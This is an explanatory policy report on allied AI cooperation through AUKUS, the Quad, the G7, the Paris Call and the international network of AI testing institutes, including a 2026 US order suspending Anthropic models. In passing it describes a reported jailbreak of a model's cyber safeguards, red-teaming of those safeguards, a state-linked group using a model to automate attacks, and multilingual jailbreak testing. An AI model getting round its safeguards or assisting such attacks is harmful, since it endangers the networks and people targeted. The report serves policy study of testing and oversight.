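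In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that their countries had demonstrated common AI algorithms for this task. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement* (2023), the ministers planned to use the algorithms on several systems, including the P-8A patrol aircraft, and to process data from each country's sonobuoys. Dstl (2023) reported that British-supplied algorithms had processed data aboard American patrol aircraft for the first time. The partners first used AI algorithms on an Australian P-8 in July 2025, during the large Talisman Sabre exercise.

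In this case a smaller ally supplied AI to the United States, whereas frontier models usually go the other way. Britain could therefore offer something in return for American technology, and the US Navy had a reason to examine British software before its crews relied on it. The ministries have given no detection rates, false alarm rates or comparisons with unaided crews. Dstl expected the algorithms to allow "timely high-volume data analysis", which is plausible, but the public evidence shows only that the software ran on the aircraft.

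### Why these three could share

Australia, Britain and the United States had shared secrets through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership for decades before AUKUS. By 2021, Stanley-Lockman found, the United States had separate test agreements with Australia and Britain, and all five Five Eyes members belonged to a Multinational Test and Evaluation Program. The three countries had already done much of the slow work of getting clearances and agreeing on who may see what.

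It also helped that each trial had one narrow task. People can count the tanks a model finds and misses, so partners can agree beforehand on what a good result looks like. Someone who steals the model learns about only one military function. A frontier model has neither advantage. Ownership was also simpler, because the systems belonged to governments or their contractors, and no company had to risk a consumer product.

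Changes to export licensing came too late to explain the 2023 trials. The ministers were still discussing proposed legislation in December 2023, and the new rules took effect in 2024. They matter more for moving from trials to a supply chain. The rules let approved companies, universities and research bodies send most military and dual-use (both military and civilian) goods, technologies and services between the three countries without a permit.

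David Nockels, the official in charge of Australia's part of Pillar II, gave figures for roughly the first two years in a June 2026 briefing, published as the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026). About 620 Australian organisations had registered to use the exemptions and had sent nearly 2,500 notices of planned exports or transfers. Australia's licence-free exports to its partners had passed $460 million, presumably in Australian dollars. These figures cover all defence trade and don't show how much of it involved AI. But an Australian company now has a much better chance of sending an improved model to a British laboratory without waiting for a permit.

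### What still gets in the way

The three governments keep an Excluded Technology List of items that still need a licence. Nockels called the list a barrier and said they were working to narrow it. Items covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international arrangement to limit the spread of missiles, are a separate problem. Australia was lobbying the US Congress to change how these items are treated through the annual defence bill for 2027.

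Cyber security accreditation is a more ordinary problem. Each country accredits companies' computer systems separately, so a small firm that satisfies Australian officials may have to start again in Britain or the United States. Companies and officials repeatedly told Nockels's department that this was one of the most pressing barriers. An industry forum for the three countries was to propose practical fixes by the end of 2026, and Australian and British ministers had agreed in February to work on staff mobility and security clearances. These obstacles would also affect joint risk testing, because a tester who cannot get a clearance or connect an accredited laptop cannot examine a sensitive model.

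It is less clear whether successful trials lead to systems in service. In 2023 the ministers aimed to put their shared AI for targeting, surveillance and protecting troops into national programmes during 2024. The Australian department's list of achievements from the year to June 2026 is mostly tests, exercises and demonstrations. In one, the partners put jointly developed AI models on robotic systems to show how they could disrupt a landing from the sea. In another, operators in Australia controlled a large British underwater drone in British waters. The public list may understate what is in service, because Nockels, who rejected the common complaint that Pillar II had delivered nothing, said much of its work was classified.

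The British defence secretary, John Healey, has been blunter. Mondaq's *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* quotes him admitting that AUKUS had for too long "talked too much and delivered too little". *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II*, from the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, describes a growing view that the pillar was a "solution in search of a problem" and that its agenda was too broad for quick results. It also credits the partners with real progress on export controls and on making their AI systems work together.

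In 2026 the AUKUS partners responded by concentrating on one large project. On 30 May the three defence ministers announced that they would develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with deliveries from 2027. Each country will first develop payloads for a different kind of task. All the payloads must fit the partners' vehicles, so that the other countries can then buy them. Joint development will come later. This is a cautious form of pooling, because each country keeps control of its own design while the partners share an interface. Australia is paying for its part from its normal defence equipment budget, so a branch of its forces is waiting to receive the result.

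AI is a supporting technology in this project, and the partners have not said how much AI the payloads will contain. They have kept running trials, and *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) reports a demonstration that October with crewed and autonomous systems. Britain and the United States have started a separate AI and autonomy partnership between their defence departments. It will work partly on protecting critical infrastructure and on systems that both countries' forces can use together, according to *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (Business Quarter, 2026). Australia is not part of the partnership, so some new military AI work between two AUKUS members is now happening outside AUKUS.

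The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (December 2026), by Bryce Barros, argues that the partners should start from a shared military problem, check whether existing equipment or new tactics could solve it, and experiment only on what remains. Barros would measure success by performance against agreed requirements and by the time from an agreed need to first use, instead of counting demonstrations. The first measure would also help with safety if the requirements included resistance to attack and limits on errors. The time measure could reduce safety, because a team judged on speed has a reason to skip a second country's tests.

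### The Quad's research and standards

The four Quad countries have worked on civilian technology, where a partner can take part without seeing the others' secrets. They have done so because the Quad cannot provide a secure military network or a common export regime. India has no mutual defence treaty with the other three, and it has long bought weapons from Russia, which makes it difficult to share sensitive military software.

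The Quad's leaders set up a working group on critical and emerging technology in March 2021. Later that year they added contact groups on AI and advanced communications to cooperate on technical standards and the research preceding them. In May 2023 they issued principles for technology standards, which favour an open, industry-led process based on consensus. A technical standard might define how to measure an AI system's error rate, or what records its maker must keep. If the four countries agreed on such definitions, an Indian laboratory's report would be easier to use in Japan. The principles do not set out a test or give any member the right to examine another's systems.

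The clearest case of joint AI research under the Quad is in farming. AI-ENGAGE (Advancing Innovations for Empowering NextGen Agriculture) brings together the four countries' research agencies. The US National Science Foundation's *AI-ENGAGE encourages collaboration on emerging technologies and agriculture* calls it the Quad's first collaboration in "use-inspired basic research", meaning basic research with a practical problem in view. Projects can use AI, robotics, sensors or communications.

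Each project must include researchers from at least three of the four countries, who write one proposal together. The American agency coordinates a single review of each proposal, and each agency pays its own country's researchers. According to the Japanese partner, JST, the agencies received 46 proposals and jointly chose six after experts from the participating countries reviewed them. Work began on 1 October 2025 and will last three years.

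NSF puts the American contribution at about $2.4 million and the other partners' at $4 million. Each project gets a little over $1 million, spread over three years and at least three countries, which pays for a few researchers and some equipment. In one project, Cornell-led teams from all four countries are developing tools that measure plant traits from images, to speed up the breeding of tomatoes, onions and strawberries. *AI projects for future ready agriculture under Quad initiative* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes the wider aim as helping farmers manage crops, pests and productivity as the climate changes.

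The projects run until autumn 2028, so it is too early for final results. So far, AI-ENGAGE has shown that four agencies can agree on one set of winners and share the cost. Joint funding of this kind could also support research on AI testing. For example, teams from three countries might compare ways of measuring whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Hindi or Japanese, without any government handing over a model.

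The Quad's foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026, Manila in July and Atlanta in October (The New Indian Express, *'Delivering results for people in Indo-Pacific'*, 2026). In Atlanta they said they intended to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial assistance for access to trusted technology, including through a new AI accelerator. *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)* (Jha, 2026) reported that the ministers did not say how much each country would contribute or how the money would be distributed. They also agreed to look for weak points in the supply of chips and AI hardware before these caused disruption. The standards work that Jha mentions concerned digital identity, and the ministers planned more cooperation on 5G and 6G networks.

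As a compromise on the technology's name, the joint text refers to "Super Intelligence", with a footnote explaining that this means artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan.

The four leaders endorsed the accelerator at a summit in Manila on 17 November. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026) says the accelerator will coordinate and fund access to trusted AI, its deployment and technical assistance across the region. The planned assistance is more than $85 million, at least 13 times the AI-ENGAGE budget, though some of it may not go to AI. The leaders did not say what would make an AI system "trusted" or who would decide. They could make the term useful by requiring an independent test before the accelerator pays for a system, and the four countries could share the testing.

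### Working systems or common research

AUKUS and the Quad share different things because their members trust each other to different degrees. AUKUS partners give each other software that can run on a military aircraft, so the recipient gains a capability and the provider risks losing a secret. Quad members share research and reviewers, and a member that left AI-ENGAGE would take little it could use against the others. Britain is not in the Quad, and India and Japan are not in AUKUS, though Japan has joined an AUKUS trial of underwater communications.

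AUKUS and Quad work could overlap on patrol aircraft. The Quad leaders plan to fly their countries' P-8 and P-3C aircraft together in a 2027 exercise, and the AUKUS partners already have algorithms that run on the P-8. But the summit text covers information sharing and maritime surveillance, and it includes no provision for India and Japan to access those algorithms. Sharing findings, such as the location of a suspicious vessel, would be much easier than sharing the software that produced them.

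Neither AUKUS nor the Quad has announced a test of a general-purpose model for catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. No such test appears in the Australian department's public list of Pillar II achievements or in the Quad leaders' statement. AUKUS might have done such work in secret, since cyber is one of its six fields. The known tests check whether a military system will keep working when an enemy interferes with it. They don't measure what harm the system could help its own user do, which a test for catastrophic risk would have to cover.

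TORVICE would still be a useful model for such a test. Australian experts could attack an American or British AI model on computers in Australia, choose their own methods and report to all three governments. The licence-free rules might make it easier to send sensitive findings to approved laboratories, depending on what the Excluded Technology List covers. A company would have less reason to welcome the findings than the armed forces had at Cultana. An army wants to learn of a fault before the enemy does, but a company that learns of one just before a launch may lose money by fixing it. The company would also have to agree to the test, because AUKUS gives Australia no power to require one.

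## The G7: from a voluntary code to the question of access to American models

The G7 has no armed forces or laboratories of its own, so its early work on AI consisted of asking companies to follow good practice and report publicly on how they did so. Access to American models became a more urgent problem in June 2026, when the United States, three days before the G7 leaders' summit, ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, including citizens of the other six members.

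### A code with a questionnaire attached

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 30 October they published its main product, a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code lists eleven actions for developers, which include looking for risks throughout a system's life, watching for misuse after release, publishing what their systems can and can't do, sharing information about incidents, and guarding model weights against theft. Other actions concern labels for AI-generated content, research priorities, technical standards and personal data.

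The code's first action recommends a mixture of internal and independent external tests, such as red-teaming. The dangers to look for include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. But the developer picks the outside testers, decides how much they may see and can keep their findings to itself. The code is voluntary, and each country may apply it in its own way.

For more than a year, outsiders had no regular way to find out whether companies followed the code. In February 2025 the OECD, a research and standards body whose members are mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for this purpose. The framework is a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, information security and incident management. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

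About 20 organisations reported in the first round, in April 2025. They included several of the most important American developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and a large group of Japanese companies, among them Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank.

These reports make companies easier to compare, but the OECD does not examine the models or audit the answers. If a developer writes that independent experts attack its models before release, readers can compare that answer with a rival's and quote it back to the company if a former employee later contradicts it. They can't tell how many days the experts had, whether the experts saw a version without guardrails, or whether anyone fixed the problems they found, unless the company discloses this. A company that stays out faces no penalty, and one that reports a weakness has no duty under the code to delay a release.

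### An early look for Washington

In 2026 the American government instead sought to see frontier models before anyone else. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

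Officials also had to design the voluntary early-access scheme. A company can ask whether its unfinished model is covered, and if it is, the government can have it for up to 30 days before the "trusted partners" do. Lobbying reportedly cut this period from 90 days, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), published by Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute. Chatham House describes the 30 days as coming before general release, but the order puts them before the first outside partners get the model and sets no waiting period for the public launch.

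The threshold for a covered model depends only on cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology would apparently fall outside the scheme. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. It does not mention allied governments. The stated purpose of the trusted partners is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A foreign electricity company could serve that purpose as well as an American one, but no ally was promised access.

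*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, calls the arrangement a "preview before the preview". It accepts that governments may have good reasons to examine models early, but objects that the threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot see the criteria. This means that even allies cannot see which models the United States considers worth worrying about.

### Two models go offline

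On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as Mythos, whose ability to find security flaws had alarmed governments. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for selected organisations. On 12 June the company received an export control directive requiring it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

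Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

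Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. As the company understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

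Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic, which never claimed the safeguards were perfect, planned to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive and to catch successful attacks by monitoring use. It kept customer data for 30 days for this monitoring.

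The case is a rare public example of a government acting on an adverse finding about a frontier model, and the process went badly. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the finding was and had no agreed scale for judging it. Two governments had helped test the safeguards, but only one decided on the response. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but that this action had not met that standard. A framework for judging the severity of flaws would have been more useful before 12 June, but RUSI reports that the White House and the company worked on one later.

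The effects abroad were immediate. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, so that they could scan their own systems. The EU had obtained an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days. SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* describes a lawsuit by Legion, a legal AI start-up whose developers in Canada could no longer use the models. Mayur Upadhyaya, head of the software company APIContext, told the magazine that some firms' automated processes had defaulted to the newest model and stopped without raising an alarm.

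### What the leaders agreed at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI, which does not use the word "access". The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further with supervisors, banks and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate", and encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies.

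In practice, this commits officials to more meetings. Better information sharing could still help. For instance, if Canada's agency learned how attackers were using a new model, the cyber expert group could warn the other members. But the paragraph gives nobody the right to use or test a model and sets no date for the officials to report back. The leaders did call on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy and fertiliser supplies.

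The summit may have produced a firmer agreement on testing. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes an agreement on sharing data, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models and algorithms, but the quoted words are not in the growth statement. If the leaders adopted this language elsewhere, they would still need to decide who evaluates the models and which models the evaluators may see.

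G7 leaders met more than a dozen AI executives over lunch on the last day of the summit. According to CNBC's unnamed sources, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis asked for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. He said the companies building the most capable systems should not shape the technology's future alone (Newsday, 2026).

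Altman's forum would suit the allies better in one respect, because testing standards could be useful even to a country with no frontier developer. A coalition led by Washington would have more influence over the companies, but Washington had just cut off its partners' access. The two ideas are compatible, since a coalition could host the forum, but neither became a binding commitment at Evian.

Smaller developers had their own interests in the discussion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, told the summit that democracies should aim to make the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. He was referring to the dominance of the United States and China, but a strong second supplier in the G7 would also have lessened the impact of 12 June. France's Mistral, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia also attended, so each G7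 country had at least one company there.

### Two arguments about dangerous software

Washington argued that a model good enough to find flaws in banks and power grids is a weapon in the wrong hands, and that safeguards don't keep it out of those hands if someone can get around them. The Commerce Department's letter cited emerging technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". An attacker anywhere in the world who got past Fable's safeguards might gain something close to Mythos, and switching the model off afterwards would not erase what the attacker had already found.

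Some evidence supported this fear. By Anthropic's own account, which RUSI cites, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. A short delay before wider release also helps defenders, because vetted organisations can use the model to repair their software before everyone else gets it.

The 2025 attack also shows a weakness in the argument, because the attackers carried it out with an older model. Nationality is a poor guide to intent as well. The directive shut out engineers at allied hospitals and water companies. If Anthropic had been able to distinguish customers by nationality, an American criminal would have kept access.

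The European leaders argued about whether allies should have access to the American models, but did not dispute that the models were dangerous. President Emmanuel Macron of France called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, but described their response as "strictly nationalist". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make companies act responsibly, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

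Von der Leyen told leaders at the lunch that European and American companies use one another's technology and that their financial systems are connected, The National reported. An unrepaired flaw in Frankfurt can therefore become a problem in New York. If only the New York bank has a model that can find the flaw, a sensible attacker will start with Frankfurt. Diplomatic sources also cited the American concern about China as a reason to share, arguing that trusted partners could help keep China from catching up by exchanging innovations.

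Macron also warned that American AI firms could lose value if their government could cut off foreign customers' access at will, and said France would put more money into its own industry in case cooperation failed. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, wanted close coordination with Washington but said that Europe also had to catch up. These statements were partly bargaining, but the threat to develop alternatives was believable. RUSI reports that a group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, had just announced plans for a sovereign frontier model.

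The allies seem to have had the better case on defending shared networks. Foreign organisations had already been using Mythos to find holes in their own systems, and cutting off their access left holes open to any attacker with a comparable tool. The allies' case was weaker for Fable, because its wide public release gave attackers the same access as defenders.

### Using a model and testing it

The solution proposed at Evian was a "trusted partners" scheme. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners, which might be countries or companies, would get access to advanced American models, mainly to build better cyber defences. Officials raised the idea with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner on 15 June. A White House official would say only that there was "an open line of communication with our allies" and that Anthropic's model still raised security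 concerns.

The executive order used "trusted partners" more narrowly, to mean whoever the developer and the US government choose to receive a model early. The allies wanted that status to cover whole countries, or at least their important companies, and to last even if US policy changed again.

Either version mainly concerns access to use a model. A Dutch water company that wants to check its control software needs an account, a reasonable usage limit and permission to run the model on its own code. It can leave most of the model's safeguards in place. Even if the model refuses to write an attack, the company may still learn where its software is vulnerable.

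Testers need deeper access to the model, permission to break its safeguards, and freedom to report results the developer will dislike. The terms of an ordinary customer account may not provide any of these.

RUSI separates the needs of governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders, which are often confused in these arguments. It found no shared understanding of what "adequate" access for evaluators means, even in the EU, where the AI Act empowers the European Commission's AI Office to demand information and evaluate general-purpose models. Developers are also reluctant to be open with that office because it regulates them.

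The EU's request shows how easily the aims of testing models and using them can merge. It sought access to Mythos to study what the model could mean for Europe, which is a form of testing, while von der Leyen's appeal at the lunch was for citizens and companies to "safely use the best AI models". A country that gained only the right to use a model could still have to rely on the developer's assurances about its safeguards, and one that gained only testing access could get no help for its hospitals.

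The June directive ignored the distinction, because its ban on all foreign nationals covered British government testers as well as foreign customers. Chatham House argued that restrictions on allied safety institutes leave everyone less prepared for a shared crisis, because fewer people collect evidence about the models. This seems right, and it suggests that future export controls should at least exempt official testers in allied countries.

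### From an emergency order to approved lists

The restrictions loosened over the next two weeks, in a way that favoured American organisations. Meanwhile, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. An Axios source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model first. Altman told staff this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach, and hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

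| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers | Not yet released |
| 26 June | Selected US companies and agencies | Off for all customers | Limited to a small group of approved partners |
| 1 July | Approved organisations, with talks on adding foreign ones | Public worldwide | Limited to a small group of approved partners |

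The Commerce Department lifted its directive on 30 June. SC Magazine UK, a trade publication and the only source for this detail, reports that Fable 5 came back the next day with a system for verifying users' nationality. Chatham House described Fable as available to the public globally, so if the magazine is right, the checks recorded users' nationality without shutting foreigners out. That would make a second ban easier to carry out, since Anthropic could exclude foreigners without cutting off American customers.

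Until July, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who could join Glasswing and Daybreak, their programmes for cyber defenders. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that, according to CNBC's sources, these partner lists would now need explicit government approval. One source expected the White House to make those decisions through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said companies took part voluntarily.

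Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense. No law required OpenAI to submit a list, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. For allies, the developer's approval may no longer be enough. A Norwegian power company that wants an American cyber model could also need approval from the White House, which has published no criteria.

The policy also had a large gap. According to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), American open-weight models, which anyone can download, were reportedly exempt from the new review, and the White House had no plans to publish its framework. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Attackers and foreign users who couldn't get an American model therefore had a capable alternative. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser,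 warned that the United States could lose the AI race by restricting itself.

By the autumn, most trusted partners were companies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America and reports confusion about how the programme works. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. But that month Washington reportedly dropped its request that companies keep unreleased models from Britain's AISI (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

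No G7 agreement naming trusted countries had become public by early December 2026. Allies instead got access piecemeal through the developers' own programmes, as NATO and several European cyber agencies did with OpenAI's Daybreak. This access has probably met the most urgent defensive needs, but it does not protect those agencies from another directive.

In November the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes its aim as combating unauthorised transfer and misuse. Japan and Britain were the only other G7 countries to sign, alongside Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Washington would presumably want such promises before it shared more. The list of signatories suggests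 that it chooses technology partners for reasons other than whether they are G7 members or democracies.

### The Paris Call

France tried a broader approach on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, together with ten companies and four civil society organisations. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

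Four of the seven G7 governments had signed, but the United States, Germany and Italy had not. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed, as did Black Forest Labs and Domyn, whose home governments did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and China did not sign. Sakana AI is on the Canadian government's list of signatories but not on the Dutch government's, and neither government explains the difference.

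The published versions of the declaration also differ slightly. The Canadian version names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas where results are urgently needed, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add verification. That addition is welcome, but the declaration contains no new procedure for it.

The signatories cited the Hiroshima process as one basis for their work, and in some ways went further. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods as well as results. If they do this, outsiders could compare test results for two models instead of two companies' descriptions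 of their own testing.

The commitment on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. This lets a company that already works with AISI continue as before, but a company that gives outsiders very little access could argue that this is also an existing practice. Developers also committed to keeping a means of shutting down models within their control, even during training.

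The signatories recognised the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including loss of human control over an AI system. Governments and companies could share these warnings among themselves and with each other. However, the signatories promised only to explore whether a new mechanism for this would help. In the meantime, an official who learned of a dangerous flaw would have to rely on existing cybersecurity contacts. Policy makers did commit to secure channels for whistleblowers, who might be the first to know of a problem but otherwise hesitate to report it.

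CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was too weak. The text supports this criticism, since it contains no deadlines, no shared limit on acceptable risk and no penalty for signatories that break their commitments. Its strongest passage commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The effect of this commitment depends on each country's own rules. In Britain, testing was still voluntary, so a developer could legally refuse to let AISI test its models. Most frontier developers were in a country that had not signed.

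## Joint tests by the international network of AI institutes

When the signatories of the Paris Call promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) had already spent two years on the practical difficulties of testing models together. Its members are government bodies that test AI, including AISI and CAISI. They have published three joint exercises, each aimed mainly at improving the tests rather than judging the models.

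### Ten members, but no alliance

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the Network at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). NIST is the American standards agency that houses CAISI. The Network first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026.

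This list does not match any alliance. It includes all of AUKUS and every Quad member except India. Five of the G7 countries have their own seats, while Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. Only four of NATO's 32 members have their own seats, and Kenya and Singapore belong to none of the five groupings that could organise allied AI work. The members have no common defence treaty or shared classified network, so the Network is better suited to sharing methods than secret information. Thurnherr's advice to keep results for unreleased models out of such a broad group fits this membership.

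The founding members agreed to work on safety research, good testing practices, common ways of interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* also lists more than $11 million in pledges from governments and philanthropies for research on AI-generated fakes. South Korea promised the largest share, $7.2 million over four years. Each funder kept control of its own money.

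The United States was the Network's first chair, but its government soon turned against the word "safety". The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that Vice President JD Vance told leaders in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI and refocused it on American innovation.

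The Network dropped "safety" from its name that December, after a meeting in San Diego. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, cited a draft document that described a "re-focus" of priorities. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gave the official explanation that the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology. Neither account says that Washington asked for the change. The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay, but Britain had also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name. The Network's work changed less than its name, because all three joint exercises had already concentrated on measurement.

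Britain now coordinates the Network. The United States remains an active member, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. But the American role in the joint tests has shrunk. The US institute helped lead the first exercise and contributed to the analysis in the second, but the published list of participants in the third includes every member except the United States. CAISI has since had more influence through its written guidance on testing.

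### One maths test, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, with input from other members. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from the American company Meta that anyone could download, so they did not need Meta to grant access. They ran the tests on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, partly to learn how well the platforms could work together.

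The institutes chose three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with agreed answers. The first contains primary school maths problems. The second contains questions about short passages, including some questions that the passages don't answer, to test whether the model makes up an answer. The third tests knowledge in 14 languages, and only the American team ran it. The testers knew that the first two were too easy to distinguish between the best models, but they wanted to examine the process of joint testing.

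The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

| Institute | Maths: correct answers | Reading: F1 score | Approach to the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic instructions and four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic instructions and no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, with step-by-step reasoning |

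The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall, the share of the right answer that the model gave. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If the right answer is two words long and the model gives those two words plus two wrong ones, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and the F1 score is about 67%.

On the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The three teams shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the way the software picked out the final number from the model's working. A model gets no marks if it runs out of space before it reaches its answer, or if the software fails to find its correct answer.

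If Singapore had tested alone, it might have published the lower figure. In a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, a similar mistake would make the model look safer than it is. The maths test is therefore a good reason to pay two or three institutes to do the same work, at least for the most important tests.

The reading scores differed because the American team spent more time improving its instructions to the model, and it scored almost ten points higher than the British team. Both scores are correct, but the American one is closer to the best the model can do, while the British one shows how it performs with little help. A government that saw only the two numbers could easily conclude that one of its allies had made a mistake.

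In the language test, the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American team had given it English examples of reasoning even when the questions were in another language. The members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer, and several members could provide native speakers.

### The same questions in ten languages

For the second exercise, in February 2025, members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. They wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English also work in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

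The institutes started with 699 English prompts, the questions or instructions a user gives a model. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, theft of intellectual property, and jailbreaks. Some were harmless, to check that the models did not refuse everything. Translating them produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests, each on its own systems. Graders from each institute then marked the answers in one to three languages.

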